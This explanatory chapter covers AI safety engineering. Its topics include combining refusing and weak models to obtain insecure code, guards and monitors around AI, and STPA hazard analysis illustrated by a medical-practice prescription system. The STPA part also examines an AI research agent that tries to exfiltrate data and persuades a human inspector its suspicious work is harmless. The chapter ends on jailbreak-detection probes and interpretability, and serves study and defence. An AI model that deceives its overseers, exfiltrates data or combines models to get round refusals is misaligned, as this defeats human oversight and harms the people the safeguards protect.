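Improving one part can also make another part worse. In a second hypothetical example, the medical practice processes 10,000 prescription items and replaces its model with one that makes half as many errors. The nurse finds so few mistakes that she starts to check less carefully.

| | Old model | New model |
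|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model | 200 (2%) | 100 (1%) |
| Errors the nurse catches | 180 (90%) | 70 (70%) |
| Errors that reach patients | 20 | 30 |

The component test correctly showed that the new model makes half as many errors, but 50% more patients receive a wrong item. The nurse would have to catch 80% of the new model's errors to keep that number from rising. Her catch rate could fall even if she were as careful as ever, because the errors that the new model no longer makes may have been the easy ones to spot. The formula for the prescription example accounts for this only if the practice measures her catch rate again with the new model. Experiments are needed to find out whether people really relax in this way.

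### Combinations of safe models

Combining parts can matter even when they belong to different products. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested whether someone could use two models together to get harmful results that neither would provide alone, in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. One test had 300 tasks, each to write a working program with a particular security flaw. The strong models, from Anthropic's Claude 3 family, nearly always refused. Most of the weaker, openly available models rarely refused but often lacked the skill to write the programs.

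The best-known result comes from Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, which together succeeded on 43% of the items. Opus alone succeeded on none, and Llama alone on about 3% at most. Other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B scored 24% alone and 50% with Opus, while Llama 2 13B never got above 4% with any partner. Jones and colleagues used Claude to write the test items and GPT-4 to judge the answers because security experts would have cost too much. They argue that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large to be explained by judging errors. That argument is reasonable for this pair, but not for the smallest differences.

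These models are now obsolete and the percentages don't apply to current ones, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them. Each developer could truthfully report that its own model had failed to produce the harmful programs, yet a user with access to both models could often obtain them. In assume-guarantee terms, each developer's claim rested on an unstated assumption about which other models people could use, and that assumption can become false whenever another company releases a model. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep testing combinations as long as a model is in use.

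### A safe whole from an unreliable part

Engineers can also build a system that is safer than the part that does most of its work. Bloomfield and Rushby, who work on systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants, think critical uses of AI should rely on this wherever possible. They argue that testing alone can prove little. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without a failure is only about 50–50. Testing alone would take about 115,000 years to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, which is roughly what regulators expect for catastrophic failures in airliners. Aircraft engineers can rely on less testing because they understand their designs. If they are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, *n* hours without a failure can support a prediction for another 10*n*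 hours. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody understands neural networks well enough to have that prior confidence.

They therefore want to put guards around the AI. A guard is a simpler component that checks what the AI is doing and steps in if it breaks a safety rule. For example, an AI might fly a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave, and an ordinary guidance system can take over and turn it back. Engineers can check both systems by established methods. For this one hazard, *A* is again short enough to write down, because it has to include assumptions about the drone's motors and the wind but not the assumption that the AI behaves well.

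Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, make a similar case for industrial plants and vehicles. They worry that engineers who insist on a safe AI will have to restrict it until it is hardly better than the software it replaces. They propose two ways of adding AI to a plant that already has a trusted control program. If the plant has an independent safety function, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor, the AI can take over routine control. A monitor watches the plant and returns control to the trusted program if the AI performs badly. An AI error may then cause an unnecessary shutdown, which is expensive but not dangerous. Engineers have to show that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the safety function.

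If there is no independent safety function, the monitor and the old program have to keep the plant safe between them. Winther and Fredriksen say that engineers must then support three claims:

1. The monitor notices when the plant goes outside set limits and hands over control before it becomes unsafe.
2. The old program can keep the plant safe from the point at which it takes over.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can stop the old program from doing so.

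None of these claims requires the AI to be right, so it could even keep learning while in use. Whether engineers can support the claims depends mainly on how quickly the plant changes. A large tank that warms up over an hour leaves plenty of time to switch, but a car approaching a junction may leave almost none.

Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car could avoid collisions with radar or laser sensors and simple rules, with no AI in the safety function. Bloomfield and Rushby see a use for such a system as a last resort, but doubt that it would be enough. They cite a US classification of accidents with 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions, and tests in which automatic brakes did not help against sideways collisions at junctions. A car that braked suddenly for every cardboard box would also be hard to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby's argument is stronger for city streets,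 though Winther and Fredriksen admit that they have simplified their examples. Designers can sometimes simplify the car's task instead, for example by running a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track, where it has much less to recognise than in traffic.

The drone's guard works because it needs only a position, which ordinary instruments can measure. A guard for a car in traffic also needs the positions of pedestrians, and engineers generally need machine learning to find them. In the 5.6 seconds before a self-driving Uber hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle in Arizona in 2018, its software classified her as a vehicle, as "other", as a bicycle, as unknown and then as a bicycle again. The software detected her but never correctly predicted her path. A guard that used the same software's output to check the car's planned movements could have missed the danger for the same reason.

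Engineers can give the guard its own sensors and model, but then they must again hope that two learned systems won't fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a compromise with several layers. A second AI-based system catches some of the first one's mistakes, so that a crude but trustworthy emergency system rarely has to act. Engineers then need to make the strong safety claim only for the emergency system, and only for hazards that it can detect.

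Guards for language models face the same limit when they have to judge meaning. A program can check whether generated code passes a formal test, however the model came to write it. But a filter for racial bias may have to work out a person's race from indirect clues, which probably requires another learned model. Human reviewers can misjudge a situation too. In 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737 and the cabin filled with smoke. The pilots knew earlier versions of the aircraft, in which the smoke would have pointed to the right engine, so they shut that one down, although several instruments correctly showed that the fault was on the left. The left engine then failed, and 47 people died in the crash near Kegworth.

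The medical practice could therefore add a simple guard that blocks any dose above a drug's published maximum, and could trust that guard however badly the model behaved. A guard that decides whether the drug suits the symptoms in a patient's message would have to interpret the message, so the practice would need evidence of how accurately it does that.

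## How is a deployed AI system analysed as a whole?

A limit on doses would protect the practice's patients from one kind of mistake. To find other hazards, the practice could use STPA, the hazard-analysis procedure built on Leveson's accident model. The analyst names the outcomes to prevent, maps who controls what, lists the commands that could lead to harm, and then looks for reasons why a person or machine might issue them. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting while the system is only a concept, because fixing a design flaw late is usually expensive.

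### Losses, hazards and controllers

The practice wants to prevent injuries from the wrong medicine and harm to patients who run out of the right one. The analyst gives each loss a matching hazard:

- H1: the pharmacy system holds an approved order that is dangerous for the patient.
- H2: a patient is about to run out of a medicine she needs, and no order is on its way.

Each hazard can be restated as a constraint. For H1, the constraint is that the pharmacy system must never hold an approved order that is dangerous for the patient. Neither hazard mentions the model. A hazard worded as "the model drafts a wrong dose" would leave out every dangerous order that starts somewhere else.

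She also has to decide where the system ends. It includes the practice's staff, software and patient records. The hospital is outside the system, even though messages pass between it and the practice, because the practice can't change how the hospital works.

In the second step, she draws the control structure, a diagram showing who or what gives commands and what information comes back. A simple version can be written as a table.

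| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Practice manager | Sets review targets; permits approval in batches | Requests cleared per day; complaints |
| Drafting software, including the model | Sends a draft to the nurse | Patient's message; patient's record |
| Nurse | Approves, corrects or rejects a draft | The draft, with the medicine list saved when the software wrote it |
| Pharmacy system | Releases or holds an order | The nurse's approval; the maximum dose |

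The feedback column matters as much as the commands. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. An aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops, but the simulator's software left this out, so pilots pressed harder and for longer. Better software would supply the missing cue, whereas stronger pedals would treat only the symptom.

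A controller also needs to know how its information could become outdated. In *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018), a controller's process model includes both the current state of the process and the ways that state can change. The nurse's screen shows her a medicine list but doesn't warn her that a hospital may have changed the patient's treatment since the software saved the list.

### Unsafe commands

The analyst next takes each command and looks for the four kinds of unsafe command that Leveson's model distinguishes. For the nurse's approval, she might write:

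| Problem | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The nurse leaves a correct draft in the queue when the patient has one day's tablets left | H2 |
| Given | The nurse approves a drug that a hospital doctor has stopped | H1 |
| Mistimed | The nurse approves a higher dose before the patient's kidney test comes back | H1 |
| Wrong length | The nurse's approval covers six monthly repeats and stays in force after the patient's kidneys get worse | H1 |

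Each entry includes the circumstances, because approving a prescription is not dangerous in itself. The last row applies only to an approval that lasts, so for a single order the analyst would write "not applicable". She doesn't yet ask how likely any of this is or whether a safeguard already covers it.

People who think of safety as avoiding bad outputs can easily overlook the first row. For example, a tester who counted only dangerous drafts would give a perfect score to a model that never drafted anything.

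### A dangerous order without a faulty part

In the fourth step the analyst looks for causes. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists software, human confusion, design errors, flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems among the things to look for. The approval of a stopped drug could come about like this:

1. At 3 p.m. on Monday a patient asks for more of her blood-pressure tablets. Her record lists them, and the model drafts a correct renewal.
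2. At 6 p.m. a hospital doctor stops the tablets because of a problem with her kidneys, and the hospital notifies the practice.
3. At 2 a.m. on Tuesday the record system loads the day's hospital messages, as its designers specified.
4. At 11 a.m. the nurse approves the waiting drafts in a batch, as the practice's rules allow. She checks Monday's draft against the medicine list saved with it, and the two agree.
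5. The pharmacy system confirms that the dose is below the maximum and releases the order.

Every part met its specification. The model copied the record accurately, the record system updated on time, the nurse made the comparison she was told to make, and the dose was within the limit. The practice had the right information for nine hours before the nurse approved the order. The danger comes from combining two schedules that are harmless separately. Any draft written after 11 a.m. waits through an overnight update, and nothing triggers the software to recheck the record.

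The analyst can now write a constraint that an engineer can build and test. Before the pharmacy system releases an order, the software must compare the patient's current record with the version the draft was based on, and send the draft back if her medicines, allergies or test results have changed.

That doesn't help if the hospital stops the tablets at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, because the message will wait until the following night. The practice therefore needs a second constraint, that the record system must load any message stopping a drug as soon as it arrives. Approving drafts at the end of the same day would stop them waiting overnight, but the record system would still load these messages too late.

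A correct command can also be carried out incorrectly. Suppose the nurse halves a dose, but the pharmacy system attaches her approval to the original draft. The patient then gets the wrong dose even though the nurse acted correctly. A constraint to prevent this would require the pharmacy system to show her the final order before releasing it.

Higher up the control structure, the practice manager sees how many requests the nurse clears but not how many errors she misses. If approvals speed up because the nurse has stopped reading carefully, the manager's figures improve, and he may raise the target. The analyst would require him to receive some measure of missed errors too. Each new constraint adds a command or some feedback, so the analyst has to check the control structure again for new ways the additions could cause harm.

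### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, analysts using STPA found all the causes that the others found and many more, at much lower cost. They add that in some cases the design had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only those using STPA found the cause. This is the right sort of test, but Leveson and Thomas helped to develop the method, and for details they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops.

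Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) observe in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* that many earlier comparisons came from people who had developed STPA or worked with its developers. In one of these, Leveson and other analysts identified 19 safety requirements missing from the official documents for a new procedure for aircraft changing altitude over oceans.

Sulaman and colleagues compared two methods of analysis on a system that warns a driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA. A second, with 20 years' experience in industry, then used failure mode and effects analysis, the part-by-part method, without reviewing the first researcher's results. They worked from the same documents and, by their own rough estimate, took about the same time.

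The STPA analyst found 22 hazards and the analyst using the older method found 21. Sulaman and colleagues report that 13 were common to both, with 9 found only through STPA and 8 only through the older method. Their hazard-by-hazard matching gives a slightly different result, because two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two on the other list. That leaves 11 STPA hazards without a counterpart, rather than 9. The combined list then has 30 hazards, of which the STPA analyst missed 8 and the other analyst missed 11.

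Neither method came close to finding everything. Both analysts found many software errors, which contradicts the claim that older methods can't find them. STPA led to a fuller account of causes, particularly of late or missing signals. It was also the only method to find hazards from interactions between components that the other missed.

The study used only one analyst for each method, so differences in the results could come from the analysts rather than the methods. The braking system also involves so little human input that neither analyst found any hazards due to human error, which is where STPA's supporters would expect it to do well. A medical practice where a nurse approves drafts would be a fairer test of that expectation.

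Other reviewers have been more favourable. Teikari, reviewing methods for nuclear control systems at the Finnish research centre VTT, reported that in some systems STPA had uncovered faults that older methods had missed. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* compares STPA with functional hazard analysis, which starts from a system's intended functions, and concludes that STPA is the better choice. The evidence supports using STPA alongside part-based methods rather than replacing them with it, because the STPA analyst in the braking study would have missed 8 hazards that a colleague found by going through the parts.

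### Hazard analysis for advanced AI

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the procedure to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. He reports that the safety policies of leading AI companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of identifying risks, but describe no systematic method. To see what a systematic method might add, he used a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, that other researchers had outlined. In that outline, the company doesn't assume that the agent is trustworthy, so other models monitor its work and a person inspects anything suspicious.

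Mylius concentrated on the unauthorised loss of the company's intellectual property. He defined the system as the whole company, so the analysis included its staff and their incentives. In one of his scenarios, staff detect that the agent is trying to send data out, but they delay shutting it down because the research is urgent and the security team lacks the authority to insist. In another, the software orders a reset of the agent's memory, but the reset fails and nothing checks whether it worked. In a third, the agent persuades the human inspector that suspicious work is harmless.

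Testing the agent alone could not reveal the first of these problems, because the cause is who may overrule whom inside the company. The third depends on both the agent and the person. An AI may be able to influence anyone above it in the control structure, including managers and regulators. A 2026 essay on loss of control, which borrows the title of Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, treats this as the main way AI differs from other things that engineers control, such as valves.

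It is harder to say how much of this Mylius owes to STPA. The earlier researchers had not meant their outline to be exhaustive, and an experienced reviewer might have thought of commercial pressure without a special procedure. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might lead to similar findings. He worked from a published design and recommends a trial on a real system, using information from its developers. STPA's clearer benefit is that it lets him trace each scenario to a command, a hazard and a loss, so when the company changes the system, its analysts can see which parts of the argument to revisit.

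Google has tried STPA on the reliability of its services, though not on AI in particular. According to Mylius, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google estimated in its report that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The estimate depends on hindsight, and Thomas was one of the report's two authors, but the work took little staff time for a company of Google's size.

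### Using AI to do the analysis

The work grows quickly with the size of the system. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calculates that 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions, because each command can go wrong in four ways, and then 320 scenarios if each unsafe action has four kinds of cause. The simplified table for the medical practice has eight commands, which could mean 128 scenarios. This is hard to reconcile with Leveson and Thomas's claim of much lower cost, though an analyst can save effort by looking only at the most serious hazards.

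Language models can draft the lists for an engineer to check. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two earlier evaluations in which about half or fewer of the outputs were correct. They hoped to improve on this by giving the model a picture of the whole control structure instead of one command at a time.

A tool of this kind is itself an AI system, and it could contribute to an accident if engineers trust a faulty analysis. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, therefore applied STPA to AI-assisted hazard-analysis tools, including their own. Most of the hazards they found were in the software around the model. For example, a tool might fail to log a request to the model, send out a report that still contains known errors, or accept a doctored system description that steers the analysis. They turned the results into 29 rules, of which 21 cover how the tool should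 write an analysis and 8 cover the surrounding software.

The tool creates a blank entry for every combination of command and problem type, so the model can't skip any, though it can still fill them in badly. In a small test with adversarial inputs, the 21 writing rules raised the tool's average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not produce a similar improvement.

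Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyse its own design to see how many of the rules it would reproduce. With two leading models, it reproduced 18 of the 21 writing rules and all 8 of the others. With a weaker pair, it reproduced 12 of the writing rules and 3 of the others. A systems-based analysis can therefore depend heavily on one component, the model that carries it out.

These scores measure agreement with a list that the researchers wrote themselves, and a program assigned them by searching for certain wording. When a language model made the same judgements, it agreed only modestly with the program (0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Tetteh and colleagues also report that an early finding, a jump to full coverage of the rules, disappeared when they repeated the experiment without randomness. These results don't establish how many real hazards the tool would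 miss in someone else's system.

### Evaluation in three layers

An analyst can complete System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) without measuring anything. Weidinger and colleagues' approach relies on measurements, which it organises into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact.

For the medical practice, the capability layer would include the component-based analyst's tests of the model and checks of the training data and any filters. At the human-interaction layer, evaluators would watch the nurse use the software during a normal working day, because people often use a system in ways its designers did not intend. They would score the nurse and the model as a pair, and return months later to see whether she had come to rely on the model too much.

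At the systemic layer they would look beyond the practice. If thousands of practices used the same model, a mistake about one drug could affect patients across the country. Some harms too slight to notice in any single practice might show up in national figures.

Evaluators can work on all the layers at once, and one exercise may provide evidence for two of them. For example, when testers try to trick a model into doing something harmful, the result is evidence of the model's capability, and the effort they needed indicates how easily a malicious user could do the same.

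The survey that Weidinger and colleagues published with the framework showed that testing was uneven in October 2023. About three-quarters of the evaluations examined text, four examined audio and none examined video, although systems that generated convincing speech and music already existed. Even well-covered subjects had large gaps. Of 83 evaluations of how AI represents social groups, 17% dealt with gender and occupation, treating gender as binary, while characteristics such as disability, age and religion received much less attention. These counts predate most of the AI systems now in use, so they are a better guide to what evaluators tend to neglect than to current practice.

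The two methods work well together because the practice can use STPA to decide what to measure. In one scenario, the nurse reads less carefully when she approves drafts in batches. To test this, evaluators could plant errors in a set of test drafts and compare how many she catches when she reviews a batch of 20 with how many she catches when she reviews drafts one at a time.

Measurement without a prior hazard analysis could easily miss the problem of the two schedules. The model would pass a capability test, because its draft matched the record it received. The nurse would do well in an afternoon's trial, because the trial would not span an overnight update. National statistics would be too coarse to reveal the cause. Weidinger and colleagues also include open-ended observation in their methods, and someone who sat in the practice for a week might notice that the medicine lists were out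 of date, but only if they were there on the right morning.

### Boundaries, probabilities and the model

STPA's results depend on who does the analysis and what they include. If the analyst had drawn her boundary around the software and the nurse, she would not have considered the manager's targets. The 2026 essay's author used one of Leveson's diagrams as a starting point for modelling AI risks at the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2024. He writes that there is "definitely an art" to choosing which systems to consider, and suggests working upwards from the deployed AI to the people who built it, their managers, and then regulators and courts. This makes an analyst less likely to leave out something important, but it doesn't tell her when to stop.

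The four steps don't produce probabilities either, so they give no way to rank the overnight update above a scenario that might occur once in a century. Mylius defends this for advanced AI, where there is little data and the harm could be severe, so expert judgement may be the best guide available.

Failure mode and effects analysis gives each failure a numerical score, but the scores can be misleading. In the braking study, the analyst rated each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the ratings. A fault in switching to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. An attacker impersonating a sensor scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, although it also had the maximum severity rating. Because the ratings are rankings, a failure that scores 80 isn't necessarily about five times as risky as one that scores 15.

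A practice can often estimate probabilities itself once it knows what to count. It could search old records for drugs that a hospital stopped while a draft was waiting. If that happened to one draft in 1,000, a practice with 400 drafts a week would approve a stopped drug about once every two and a half weeks.

Old records are less useful for analysing the model's own behaviour. The analyst can list "the model raises a dose although its instructions forbid it" as easily as a late update, and she can block that error by having the pharmacy system compare each dose with the last one a doctor approved. But a simple check won't catch the model leaving a patient's mention of chest pain out of the summary it gives the nurse. The practice therefore has to decide how many original messages the nurse should read, which depends on how often this model omits such things.

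Mylius's analysis has a similar gap. One safeguard in his example is a less capable model that monitors the agent, and he assumes in describing the system that this model cannot deceive anyone. If that is wrong, every scenario that relies on its reports needs revising. STPA helped him set out where the company depends on the monitoring model, but only evidence about that model could justify trusting it.

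## How are a model's internals analysed?

Testing a model's behaviour is one way to find out whether it deceives people or leaves out a patient's symptoms. Anyone who has the model's weights can also record the activity inside the network while it processes a message. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that understanding a network means knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on unfamiliar inputs, or to reach another practical goal such as controlling it. They think mechanistic interpretability is still a long way from most of its goals.

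Single neurons are poor units of analysis because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction in the space of neuron activations and only a few features are active at once. Most current methods therefore look for these directions.

### Probes

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can train a probe to look for it. She collects messages, labels each one according to whether the concept is present, runs them through the model and records the activity *h* at one layer. The probe multiplies each number in *h* by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

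*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *w*·*h* is the weighted sum and *b* is a constant. Suppose a layer has three neurons with activity (2, 0, 1), the probe's weights are (1, −1, 0.5) and *b* is −1. The total is 2 + 0 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of about 0.82. Training changes the probe but not the model.

The medical practice could use a probe to check whether the model's activity carries the information that a patient has poor kidney function. An AI company might use one to check for information that a user intends harm. Both should distrust a probe that works only on messages like those in its training set.

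In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a test of this kind. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in messages to Gemma 2, an openly released Google model. Some of the messages included jailbreaks, wordings meant to trick a model into complying. The final test used new data containing different jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful. They report that an ordinary probe trained on 4,046 examples scored about 0.999 on 3,850 new ones. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful message above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

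In an early version of Smith and colleagues' training data, all the harmful examples were instructions, and only the harmless set contained questions. A probe could have done well by detecting question marks, and would then have failed on a harmful question. They removed the clues of this sort that they found before comparing methods. The reliability of the excellent score therefore depended on this work, and a company that skipped it could get an equally good score on its own test set from a useless probe.

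### From correlation to cause

Even a probe that works on new data shows only that the activity carries some information, which the model may not use. For example, a layer could contain a clear record of the patient's kidney function without that record affecting the dose in the draft.

Researchers test whether a model's internal activity affects its output by changing that activity and observing the result. In a method called patching, they copy activity from one run of the model into another. Sharkey and colleagues use the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is" as an example. If copying a piece of activity from the Italian run into the French one changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", that piece helps to determine which capital the model names. The test doesn't identify what makes the model answer with a city, because that is the same in both runs.

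Steering is a simpler intervention, in which a researcher adds a direction *v* to the activity:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength, and a negative value suppresses the concept. This work is often called representation engineering, especially when the direction comes from comparing two groups of prompts. For example, if the average activity is (3, 1) for messages about poor kidney function and (1, 1) for other messages, then *v* is the difference, (2, 0). Adding half of *v* to an activity of (1, 4) gives (2, 4). If the model then drafts a lower dose, the researcher has some evidence that this direction affects dosing.

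She should also add random directions of the same length. If they lower the dose just as often, the model is probably reacting to the disturbance rather than to anything about kidneys. A large change can move the activity far from anything that occurs in normal use, so strange behaviour afterwards may be weak evidence of how the undisturbed model works. An unchanged dose doesn't prove that the representation was irrelevant either, because networks sometimes have backup parts that take over when a researcher removes something.

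Developers are interested in steering because it might let them strengthen a safe behaviour without retraining the model. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying features linked to refusal made a model better at resisting jailbreaks but worse on several general benchmarks, even when the inputs were safe.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only the concepts that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder works without labels, so it might reveal something that nobody was looking for. It is a small network that rewrites the activity *h* as a list of feature strengths *z*, then tries to rebuild the activity from that list:

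*z* = *f*(*Ah* + *c*)

*ĥ* = *Bz* + *d*

*A* and *B* are tables of weights, *c* and *d* are constants, and *f* sets most of the strengths to zero. Each column of *B* is the direction of one feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = |*h* − *ĥ*|² + *λ* × (penalty for active features)

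The first term measures how badly the reconstruction *ĥ* misses the real activity, and *λ* sets the price of using more features.

In a made-up example with two neurons, the activity is (3, 5) and the autoencoder has three features: "kidney disease" (1, 0), "old age" (0, 1) and "elderly kidney patient" (0.6, 0.8). The penalty is *λ* for each feature in use.

| Description of the activity | Squared error | Loss if *λ* = 1 | Loss if *λ* = 0.1 |
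|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × elderly kidney patient | 0.36 | 1.36 | 0.46 |
| 3 × kidney disease + 5 × old age | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 5 × elderly kidney patient + 1 × old age | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |

When the penalty for each active feature is high, the single-feature description has the lowest loss, but it leaves part of the activity unexplained. A low penalty gives two different descriptions the same loss, so the loss can't be used to choose between them. Real autoencoders have thousands or millions of features, and many simply allow a fixed number to be active at once, such as 64.

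Researchers then have to work out what each feature means. They usually label it by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, or ask a language model to do so. This is risky because people can find a plausible interpretation of almost any direction, even an arbitrary one. A label deserves some trust if it correctly predicts which new texts will activate the feature, and more if steering along the feature has the effect the label suggests.

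The most ambitious hope was to list every feature in a model and use the list to check claims such as "this model will never lie". The list would have to be complete, and ideally two people working separately would produce the same one.

### Missing activity and unstable features

Researchers measure how much an autoencoder leaves out by replacing the model's real activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checking how much worse the model performs. According to Sharkey and colleagues, an autoencoder with 16 million features reduced GPT-4's text prediction to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. For the much smaller GPT-2, performance on a task fell by 10% with autoencoders trained on text from that task and by 40% with ones trained on general text. Much of what the reconstruction misses can be predicted from the original activity, so it isn't just noise.

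Training autoencoders on a narrow domain may help. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained autoencoders only on medical text and got better reconstructions than with broad data. This might suit the medical practice, although such an autoencoder could be poor at detecting when a model is doing something unrelated to medicine.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features are the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading types of autoencoder on artificial data they had created, whose true features they knew. Three of the four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Artificial data may be harder or easier to analyse than a real network, but nobody has a list of a real network's true features to check against.

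A larger autoencoder often splits a single feature into several narrower ones. In a related problem called absorption, a narrow feature stops a broad one from activating. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention a feature for words that start with L, which may not activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. Similarly, someone monitoring a model through a feature labelled "dangerous dose" could miss dangerous doses of a drug that has its own feature.

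Paulo and Belrose's main finding is that two autoencoders trained on the same model and data can learn largely different features when only the random numbers that training starts from are changed. With 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the two runs shared only 30% of their features. With about 33,000 features on the smaller Pythia 160M, they shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run. Many of the unshared features had sensible labels, so a sensible label doesn't mean the feature would appear in another run.

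Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found more agreement between runs than Paulo and Belrose did, with an average feature reappearing in about 75% of the other runs. The two results are compatible, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller autoencoder and a looser test for whether two features match. Paulo and Belrose had already found that smaller autoencoders agree more.

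Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the unstable features matter by deleting features from the reconstruction and feeding the result back into the model. Deleting stable features did much more damage than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to input such as punctuation and fragments of words. As a group, they covered much the same region of the activity in each run, although each run divided the region up differently. This makes the instability less alarming for someone who wants a general picture of a model, but it is still a problem for a safety argument that depends on one named feature.

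### The Google DeepMind comparison

Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a task people already cared about, so they chose detecting harmful intent. They expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to work better on new jailbreaks than an ordinary probe, which can use any pattern in the model's activations.

The ordinary probe performed best. A detector that used the best single feature couldn't fit the training data well. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data and did well on similar messages, but it was clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the reconstructed activity, which scored about 0.002 lower than a probe on the real activity for familiar data and 0.048 lower for new data. Testing only on familiar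 messages would therefore have missed most of the loss.

The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They called the result disheartening but not enough to justify the change by itself, and pointed to other groups' failures. One of these groups, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match autoencoders at several tasks where they had first seemed promising. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about that study, the researchers say that apparent advantages repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a good alternative.

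Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected in the comments that the DeepMind experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even an autoencoder that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not produce a better detector, because detectors that use only a few concepts don't necessarily generalise better. He also said that an ordinary probe hardly counts as interpretability if people use it only to sort messages and never examine the direction it found.

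Marks is right that the experiment can't show whether the features were the true ones. But a company that has labelled examples and wants to detect harmful messages should still use the probe. The case for autoencoders is stronger when nobody has labels or knows what to look for. For instance, the DeepMind team discovered the clue about question marks with an autoencoder, though Kantamneni and colleagues showed that simpler methods can find such clues too.

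### Circuit tracing

Features describe what a model represents at one point in its calculation. To find out how it gets from there to an answer, researchers trace a circuit. They choose a task, draw the features as points in a diagram, estimate how strongly each one drives the later ones, and discard the weak links. Then they guess what the remaining features do and test the guess. In the simplest version, the influence of feature *i* on a later feature *j* is

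influence = *z*ᵢ × *w*ᵢⱼ,

where *z*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is how much *j* changes for each unit of *i*.

Suppose "poor kidney function" has a strength of 4 and a weight of −0.5 on "high dose", so its influence is −2. "Severe pain" has a strength of 3 and a weight of 1, so its influence is 3. The total is 1, and the model drafts a high dose. On this account, the model represented the kidney problem, but the pain outweighed it. A model that had missed the kidney problem would need a different remedy.

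The researcher can also test this account by switching off "severe pain". The total then becomes −2, and the model should stop drafting a high dose. If it still drafts one, the diagram is wrong or incomplete. A developer could use the same method to check whether a model approved a request because of the patient's record or because of an instruction hidden in the message.

The weights usually come from a calculation that is exact only for very small changes, but switching off a feature is a large change. Circuits built from sparse autoencoders also miss whatever the autoencoders miss, and some diagrams include an extra point for everything the features failed to explain. Sharkey and colleagues say that a circuit may match the model's average behaviour on a task but be a poor guide to individual cases. This matters for safety because the practice would mostly want to understand the rare bad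 draft. Researchers have also tended to choose tasks that are easy to define, so their successes make circuit tracing look easier than it would be for an arbitrary task.

### Concepts that a model could put into words

A newer method avoids training an autoencoder. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for the concepts that a model is in a position to mention, whether or not it does so. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activity would affect the model's final layer, at that point in the text and later. They average this over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, *J*. They then apply *J* to the activity and use the model's own last step, *W*, to turn the result into a score for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary:

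scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

"Norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns them into probabilities. The words with the highest probabilities are those that this activity tends, on average, to make the model output.

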